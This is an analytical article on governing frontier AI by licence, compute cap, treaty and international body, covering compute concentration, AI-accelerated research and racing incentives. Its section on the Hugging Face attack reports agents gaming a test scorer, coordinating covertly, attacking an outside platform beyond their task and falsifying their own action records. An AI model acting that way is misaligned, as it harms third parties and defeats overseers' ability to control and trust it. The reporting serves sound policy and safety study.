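# Governing frontier AI by treaty, licence and compute cap

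## Frontier AI, its few developers and the tools for governing them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and operate a computer, whereas most older AI programs did one job each. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, politicians and some of the companies have argued that public authorities should use licences, limits on computing power, treaties and international bodies to control who may do this work and how fast it goes. The proposals differ widely, and several come from firms that would hold the licences.

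### How companies make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the training software changes the weights slightly whenever the model gets something wrong. This produces a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones, alternating this with tests until the model behaves as they want. They then connect it to other software, such as filters for harmful requests, web access, or tools that let it act as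 an agent.

After that, the company puts the model to use through internal deployment to its own staff or external deployment to customers or the public. External users usually reach the model over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's machines. Some developers instead publish the weights, which lets anyone download and run the model (an open-weight model), and nobody can then recall it. Outsiders know least about internal deployment, and a company may be using a model before any regulator or customer has heard of it.

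Chips make frontier AI expensive. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2 had four years earlier. By early 2026, acquiring what was needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company also needs far more chips than its biggest training run uses, because it has to try out ideas first and serve users later. OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and doing research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that in 2024 most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and training went on experiments rather than final training runs.

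### The developers and their share of the chips

Five American developers have the most computing power, or compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Its latest company estimates are for December 2025. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips running worldwide at that date amounted to roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents, depending on how long new chips wait for installation. The last column gives each company's estimate divided by this world total.

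| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the world's running AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

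Together that comes to between 38% and 51%, though Epoch AI judged that the five probably had less than half. The AI chips that the frontier developers do not use serve smaller language-model companies, social media feeds, image generators, biology and much else.

This may not last. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5 times a year according to Epoch. In a deliberately naive projection by Epoch, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everyone else have about 80% within five years.

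The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Tencent and ByteDance. Epoch AI has not yet published comparable estimates for them (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026), but its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese totals are hard to estimate, partly because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, around a third of all the compute in China.

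Chinese developers have much less hardware but are only months behind, at least on the measure Epoch has used for hacking and other cyber skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that measure, scores where the best closed models stood six or seven months earlier. Other countries also have developers, including Mistral in France and LG in South Korea, but Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models.

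OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Developers sometimes rent from rivals, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of xAI's first Colossus data centre. Renting is convenient for regulators, because both the developer and the data centre's owner know about a large training run.

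### Four instruments

A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before doing something the law otherwise forbids. The authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or take it away. Registration only requires a developer to tell the government what it is doing, without waiting for an answer. A licence can cover training, release or both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines both kinds. Regulators would have to approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and would later use independent tests to decide whether the finished model could go on sale.

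A compute cap is an amount of compute that no one, or no one without an exemption, may exceed. It differs from a compute threshold, above which some duty begins, such as reporting, testing or applying for a licence. Existing laws use thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches extra obligations to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Caps appear mostly in proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and describes several with tiers: ordinary developers work under supervision above the lowest compute level, only a joint international laboratory may build above the next, and in some versions nobody may build above the highest.

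A treaty is a binding agreement between states. It normally puts no duty on companies directly, so each government has to turn its promise into domestic law and enforce it. Scholefield and her co-authors list the usual reasons for a treaty. Checking compliance needs foreign help because the chip supply chain crosses borders, the harms would cross borders too, and states that fear falling behind one another may neglect safety. Their draft treaty sets a threshold above which developers must accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would carry out the audits and could order a pause.

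An international body is a standing organisation that states create to do continuing work, such as inspecting sites or revising a threshold. The most cited model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that civilian material does not go into weapons. Proposals for AI include scientific panels, inspectorates and joint laboratories. Belfield proposes a treaty on chips under which the agency would certify that a country regulates its frontier developers properly, and countries without the certificate could not import advanced chips.

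### One training run under each instrument

Suppose a company in Texas decides in January to train a model on 100,000 H100s from February to April. The training run would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company sets aside May and June for post-training and tests. Its own engineers will start using the model in July, and customers will get it in October.

How much a licence achieves depends heavily on which step it covers. If the law requires a licence to train a model, the company must submit its plans and can't start training until the regulator approves them. If the law requires a licence only for release, the regulator has no say until after training, when it reads the test results and may ask for more safeguards. By then the company's engineers may have had the model for months and may have used it to help build its successor, and a spy could have stolen the weights.

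A cap also takes effect in January, but it applies however good the company's safety plan is. If the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, the company has to cut the run to a third of its size or find a way to get more out of each operation. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would prohibit anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the size of this run.

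The treaty has no direct effect on the company in January. It matters if the company considers moving the run to a data centre abroad, because the other country has promised to apply the same rules. It also matters to the US government, which wants assurance that no developer in China is doing what the Texan company is forbidden to do.

Inspectors from an international body would visit between February and April to compare the number of chips and the records of their use with the company's declaration. If states had instead given a joint laboratory the sole right to train models of this size, the training run would take place there, and the company might contribute staff or rent out chips.

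Most serious proposals combine the instruments. A threshold determines who needs a licence, a treaty commits other countries to the same system, and a body checks that they comply.

### Few developers exist; should the law keep them few?

Belfield argues that rules can reach frontier AI developers because there are only five to ten companies to cover, and the supply chain behind them is narrower than the one for nuclear material. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

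This could stop being true. Belfield lists developments that would undo it, including better algorithms, training spread over many sites, and an end to the pattern in which more compute reliably makes better models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that decentralised training, together with distillation (training a small model on the answers of a stronger one), has already made many projects less dependent on huge central facilities. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, though, so it helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead. Spending figures suggest that the number of developers at the very top will stay small for some years, but it is much less clear whether the number a few months behind them will.

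The other claim, that the law should keep the number of developers small, does not follow from there being few companies now. A government could take advantage of having only five or ten firms to inspect and still admit any newcomer that meets the conditions, just as driving licences do not limit the number of drivers. Above a certain size, the plans for a joint international laboratory permit only one developer, so their supporters have to explain why one is safer than several.

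A licence may be open to everyone on paper but still require audits, defences against foreign spies and official approval to buy chips. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of a frontier training run, which seems right for a company that spends billions. Compliance is harder for a start-up that must satisfy the regulator before it has any revenue. A law written for the few existing developers could therefore keep new ones out, which would benefit the existing companies even though nobody had argued for that outcome.

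### From 2023 to 2026

Most of these ideas entered politics within two months. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risk, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulators and for the tracking of large pools of compute. The letter quoted OpenAI's remark that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute, and added, "That point is now." More than 31,000 people have signed it, but the laboratories did not pause.

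On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. His written statement for the hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), asked for "licensing or registration requirements", which is a weaker request because a government that only registers developers cannot turn one down. Senator Lindsey Graham had compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can simply go and build a reactor. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, asked for a safety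 review before wide release, like the one American regulators require for medicines. Each company's position suited its business, since OpenAI would have been among the first to hold a licence and IBM was not competing to build the largest models.

Six days later Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed "something like an IAEA" with power to inspect the most advanced projects, and said companies and open-source projects well below that level should need no licence. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much capabilities grow each year. They argued against trying to stop development altogether, because that would take something close to global surveillance and might still fail.

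Legislators were more cautious. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models above the same threshold, while the European Union passed its AI Act. Campaigners asked for more. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, with over 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In 2026 the US government in effect began deciding which models companies could release, although Congress had passed no law requiring a licence.

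## Does the pace of AI development call for binding control?

People who want binding rules for frontier AI often start from how fast it is developing. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities grow faster than law can respond, and AI that does AI research may speed them up further.
2. Some of the harms would be severe and irreversible.
3. Competition punishes any developer or state that slows down alone.
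4. So few developers matter that binding rules could reach all of them.

Advocates of binding control conclude that governments should have rules in force before dangerous AI systems exist, and that the rules should cover every developer able to build one. They argue that competition would lead developers to break voluntary promises, and that a law passed after a catastrophe would come too late.

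### Can the law keep up?

Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the Act entered into force in August 2024.

A common measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks a model can finish, based on how long they take a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. Over the 40 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force, a four-month doubling time multiplies task length by about a thousand, and even a seven-month doubling time multiplies it by about fifty.

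Rapid AI development is a problem for detailed statutes too, even ones that pass quickly. If a legislature writes a fixed list of dangerous abilities into law, the list will probably be out of date within a couple of years. The pace of development is therefore a stronger argument for an agency that can revise its own rules than for any particular rule.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The more alarming claim is that progress is accelerating because AI now does much of the research. The extreme case would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. No company has got that far, but several publish figures on how close they are.

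By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and a later securities filing put the share at over 90% for September. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that they got about four times as much done as they would without AI, which the company also thought somewhat high.

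Anthropic's experiments are more informative than its line counts. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, agents spent a total of 800 hours on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

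Anthropic itself says that the models still fall well short at choosing problems. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its test suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic argues that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI anyway, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that it says Claude does well.

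OpenAI's figures are just as uneven. *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published on 18 November, covers its own researchers and their coding agents. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the heaviest users among the researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day, and that OpenAI still described people as central to the work.

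None of this measures whether the models themselves are improving faster. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

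The public part of the estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. In Anthropic's version of the index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR had further evidence that it found more persuasive, but Anthropic redacted most of it on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers cannot check that part.

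Epoch AI's independent benchmarking, by contrast, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, cites this finding in its review of the evidence. The two results may be compatible, because outside testers mostly see released models, while METR also saw scores for internal ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic brought out Claude Mythos, with growth otherwise at the old rate, and that the continuing acceleration appears only when the internal models are added. If that is right, a government that tests only released models will find out about an acceleration months late.

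The speed-up may also have occurred mainly at Anthropic. METR suggests that its figure for the whole industry is lower, at 1.4, either because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the index did underrate the earlier models, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

### What a doubling would imply

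Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that AI would have to help researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress.

AI progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. For total progress to double to four units a year while compute still adds one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and compute for experiments, and Cotra adopts a simple formula in which the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up,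 or four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits this result. OpenAI's figures fit less well. If AI makes all of a researcher's work ten times faster, people can spend at most a tenth of their former time on the work left to them, yet OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. However, agents that need some help can still save a lot of time, and the figures come from different companies. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's industry-wide 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give about a threefold gain in labour, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

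Cotra also worries that the gains will compound, in which case a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But nobody has yet observed the compounding. IFP points out that even full automation of AI research might do no more than sustain the present trend if data run short or if skill at tasks with checkable answers fails to carry over to messier work.

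Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic's staff thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Early in November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had.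 In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company that sets its own threshold and does its own measuring has a lot of room to decide when the threshold applies, and this seems a better argument for outside rules than the exact size of the speed-up.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The case for severe harm relies heavily on one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI invited outside investigators, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at the company.

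OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. Each agent got a piece of software with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Over about five days some 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in a small way in about 7% of the records the investigators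 checked.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates and questions and had the right to redact non-public information, although the investigators said they had noted any important redactions. The investigation did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. It shows that a leading developer could fail to keep its agents apart, and that large numbers of them could then work together on something nobody had asked for. It does not show that such a failure would be catastrophic; that claim relies on forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked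 computers, which might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

Biology gives a clearer case of irreversible harm. IFP notes that current models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. An engineered virus could spread before anyone had a countermeasure, and faster progress in AI would leave less time to prepare one. The case for acting in advance rests mostly on such harms, because courts and regulators can deal with ordinary damage afterwards.

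The Hugging Face attack took place during a company's internal tests, so a law that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered it.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

A simple game can model competition between two developers, A and B. Each chooses either to pace (limit how fast its models' capabilities grow) or to race. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets, in arbitrary units.

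| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. The same is true for B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a government fines any developer it catches racing. If the fine is F and the probability of detection is q, the expected fine is qF. When the rival paces, racing yields 4 − qF and pacing yields 3; when the rival races, racing yields 2 − qF and pacing yields 1. Either way, pacing is better only if qF is greater than 1. If the government catches half of all offenders, the fine has to exceed 2. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10, two and a half times the most a racer can win. A company may not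 be able to pay that much, so a regulator that catches few offenders would need other penalties, such as taking away the right to train large models.

The 4 in the table is a guess. If AI-driven research turns a lead of a few months into a permanent one, racing against a pacer might be worth 10, and qF would then have to exceed 7. Control would therefore become harder to enforce because of the same acceleration that makes it seem urgent.

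But the payoff from racing while the other developer paces could also be less than 3, because a developer that races ahead may suffer from its own accidents or a public backlash. Suppose it is only 2.5. Each developer now prefers to pace if the other does, even without a fine, but still prefers to race if the other races. Their choices therefore depend on how far they trust each other. If A thinks that B will pace with probability p, pacing yields A an average of 1 + 2p and racing yields 2 + 0.5p, so A should pace if p is above two-thirds. An expected fine of only 0.5, which would change nothing in the original game, lowers that threshold to one-third. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing could be enough on their own to get both to pace.

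Repeated play can help even in the original game. If B would respond to a single round of racing by racing in every later round, then A gains 1 now by racing and loses 1 in each later round. Pacing is then worthwhile if A values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if B notices that A has raced, and if A's head start has not already decided the contest.

The companies' public statements don't show which of these games they are playing. Sam Altman, Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, have all suggested that they would support managing the pace of development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. These statements might mean that the companies would willingly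 slow down if others did. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same statements, because it too gains if its rivals slow down. How the companies act when slowing down would hurt them would be better evidence, and in 2023 no laboratory took up the call for a six-month pause.

Competition law is also an obstacle, because it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. A law binding all the companies would remove both this legal problem and each company's fear of being the first to hold back.

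### The lead over China

The rules also have to cover everyone who might benefit from racing. The US government could probably manage this at home, because there are only five American developers and a handful of companies renting out the data centres. Chinese developers would be harder to cover. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but Z.ai is only six or seven months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's measure of cyber skills. If American companies delayed their progress by a full year and nothing else changed, Z.ai would overtake them on that measure.

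Developers who are behind rely partly on distillation, and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. IFP wants the United States to lengthen its lead first, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so that it can slow down for longer. Without a longer lead, a delay as long as the one Amodei wants would require China to slow down too. The small number of developers makes binding rules practical within one country, but is not enough to make them practical everywhere.

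### What would developers do with the extra time?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They want governments to be able to slow AI down, but do not ask them to do so now. IFP found three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to pace is a good response. The letter does not argue for any of them in detail. IFP thought the first had empirical support, although dates vary. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have talked of full automation by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR is that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

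In September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave the summer's acceleration and the Hugging Face attack as the two reasons. The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
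2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify it.

Anthropic's commitment does not slow the company down. It gives up some secrecy and would let rivals check whether Anthropic was keeping a later agreement, which is useful in a race whose outcome depends on trust. The measures that would slow anyone down depend on other companies and on governments. In November, Amodei followed the essay with an outline for legislation.

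Amodei also tried to answer an old objection to pauses, that nobody knew what to do with the time. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. An extra year or two, he argues, would let researchers find the causes, companies fix the misbehaviour, and outside evaluators confirm the fixes. The public would also have longer to discuss how society should use AI.

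Slower development could plausibly give companies more time for safety work, but they could just as easily spend the extra months on products. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment. To do more than delay development, a binding rule would have to specify what a developer must show before continuing.

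IFP suggests a conditional rule. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed that level would have incentives to move staff and chips from the risky work to safety research, defences or ordinary applications. Progress might still be much faster than today. The advantage is that people who disagree about the future can agree on such a rule, since those who expect no dramatic acceleration also expect that no company will ever reach the level. However, someone would have to measure honestly whether a company had crossed it.

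Others think this is far too weak. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, said in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If he is right, building tools for later use is a poor response. But if Epoch AI's August result is the better guide, a pause now would give up a great deal for little benefit.

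### The sceptics and the companies' interests

Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei himself writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, each year of delay will lead to preventable deaths, which the four premises leave out. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the harm avoided is greater than the benefit postponed. This is easier to believe for a short delay in the riskiest research than for a cap on everything, since hospitals and businesses have hardly begun to use existing models. Some sceptics think AI will spread slowly through the economy anyway, which would give legislators more time than one would expect from the benchmarks.

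The leading AI companies also have a financial interest in this debate. Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, at about the time it was saying publicly that its models were accelerating its own research. That claim is a warning, but it also promotes the models. Pacing could also help the leading companies by reducing what they must spend to keep up, holding back rivals, and introducing safety requirements that they can afford more easily than a newcomer can. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulatory capture.

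Not all the evidence points to hype, however. In August Anthropic's public statement was more cautious than its private estimate. METR took no payment for its assessment, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group that works with METR, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR depends on the companies for access, and says it could lose some of that access by criticising their redactions. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague review that person's work.

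Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would let legislators read, unredacted, the evidence that METR found most persuasive before they decide how much to rely on it.

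## Are a few accountable developers safer than many?

Congress could subpoena Anthropic because Anthropic is a known company with records to hand over and executives whom a court could punish for refusing. People who want to confine frontier AI to a few developers usually have this sort of accountability in mind. But a company can be easy to find and still answer to nobody. A developer is fully accountable only if it meets four conditions:

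1. The authorities know who is building the model and who makes the decisions.
2. Outsiders can inspect its systems, records and staff, including the parts it would prefer to keep private.
3. It has to give reasons for its decisions that someone competent can check.
4. Someone can penalise it, and would.

### Does a small number make developers accountable?

Developers are easy to identify at the moment, mainly because chips are expensive. A training run that fills a data centre is hard to hide, whether five or fifty companies can afford one.

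Having fewer developers makes inspection easier, but perhaps by less than one would expect. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing five companies would take about three person-years, and assessing a hundred would take about sixty. An agency of sixty inspectors would be small, although METR examined only one question and few people have the skills to do this work.

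The bigger obstacle so far has been that inspectors need the companies' consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies rather than single models, examining whether AI agents inside them had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. According to a METR employee who ran the exercise and described it on the blog Planned Obsolescence, every question in METR's questionnaire to the companies needed an obvious link to the risk of AI escaping control, so METR could not simply ask them to describe their training process. A friend of the employee compared the exercise to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and for months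 only a tiny group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared.

Outside evaluators' access improved in the autumn. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors a month later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Both companies acted voluntarily, and only in late 2026, even though there were so few developers to inspect.

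It is also unclear what would count as a good reason for a developer's decisions. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the model to pass them. An auditor can therefore establish that a company followed its own safety policy without knowing whether the policy is any good, and reducing the number of developers would not change that.

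Penalties may become harder to impose when there are few developers. If a regulator suspends one of ten, customers can switch to the other nine, but suspending the only developer would deprive hospitals, businesses and the armed forces of their best AI all at once, so the government would be very reluctant to do it. Governments have had the same trouble penalising very large banks. In the racing game described earlier, a developer paces only if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is high enough. Having few developers raises the chance of detection but may lower the penalty a government is willing to impose.

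### Fewer targets and less racing

The case for few developers relies more on safety than on accountability. Every company that holds a dangerous model's weights is another place where thieves might steal them or staff might lose control of them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), examines the extreme case of a single Western project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can.

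A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and would probably get the government's best protection. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a large enough project could be more exposed than several smaller ones. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might start attacking it sooner. Forethought concludes that a single project would probably keep the weights from less capable thieves, but that its effect on the risk of Chinese theft is unclear. The US government could provide or require strong security at several companies too.

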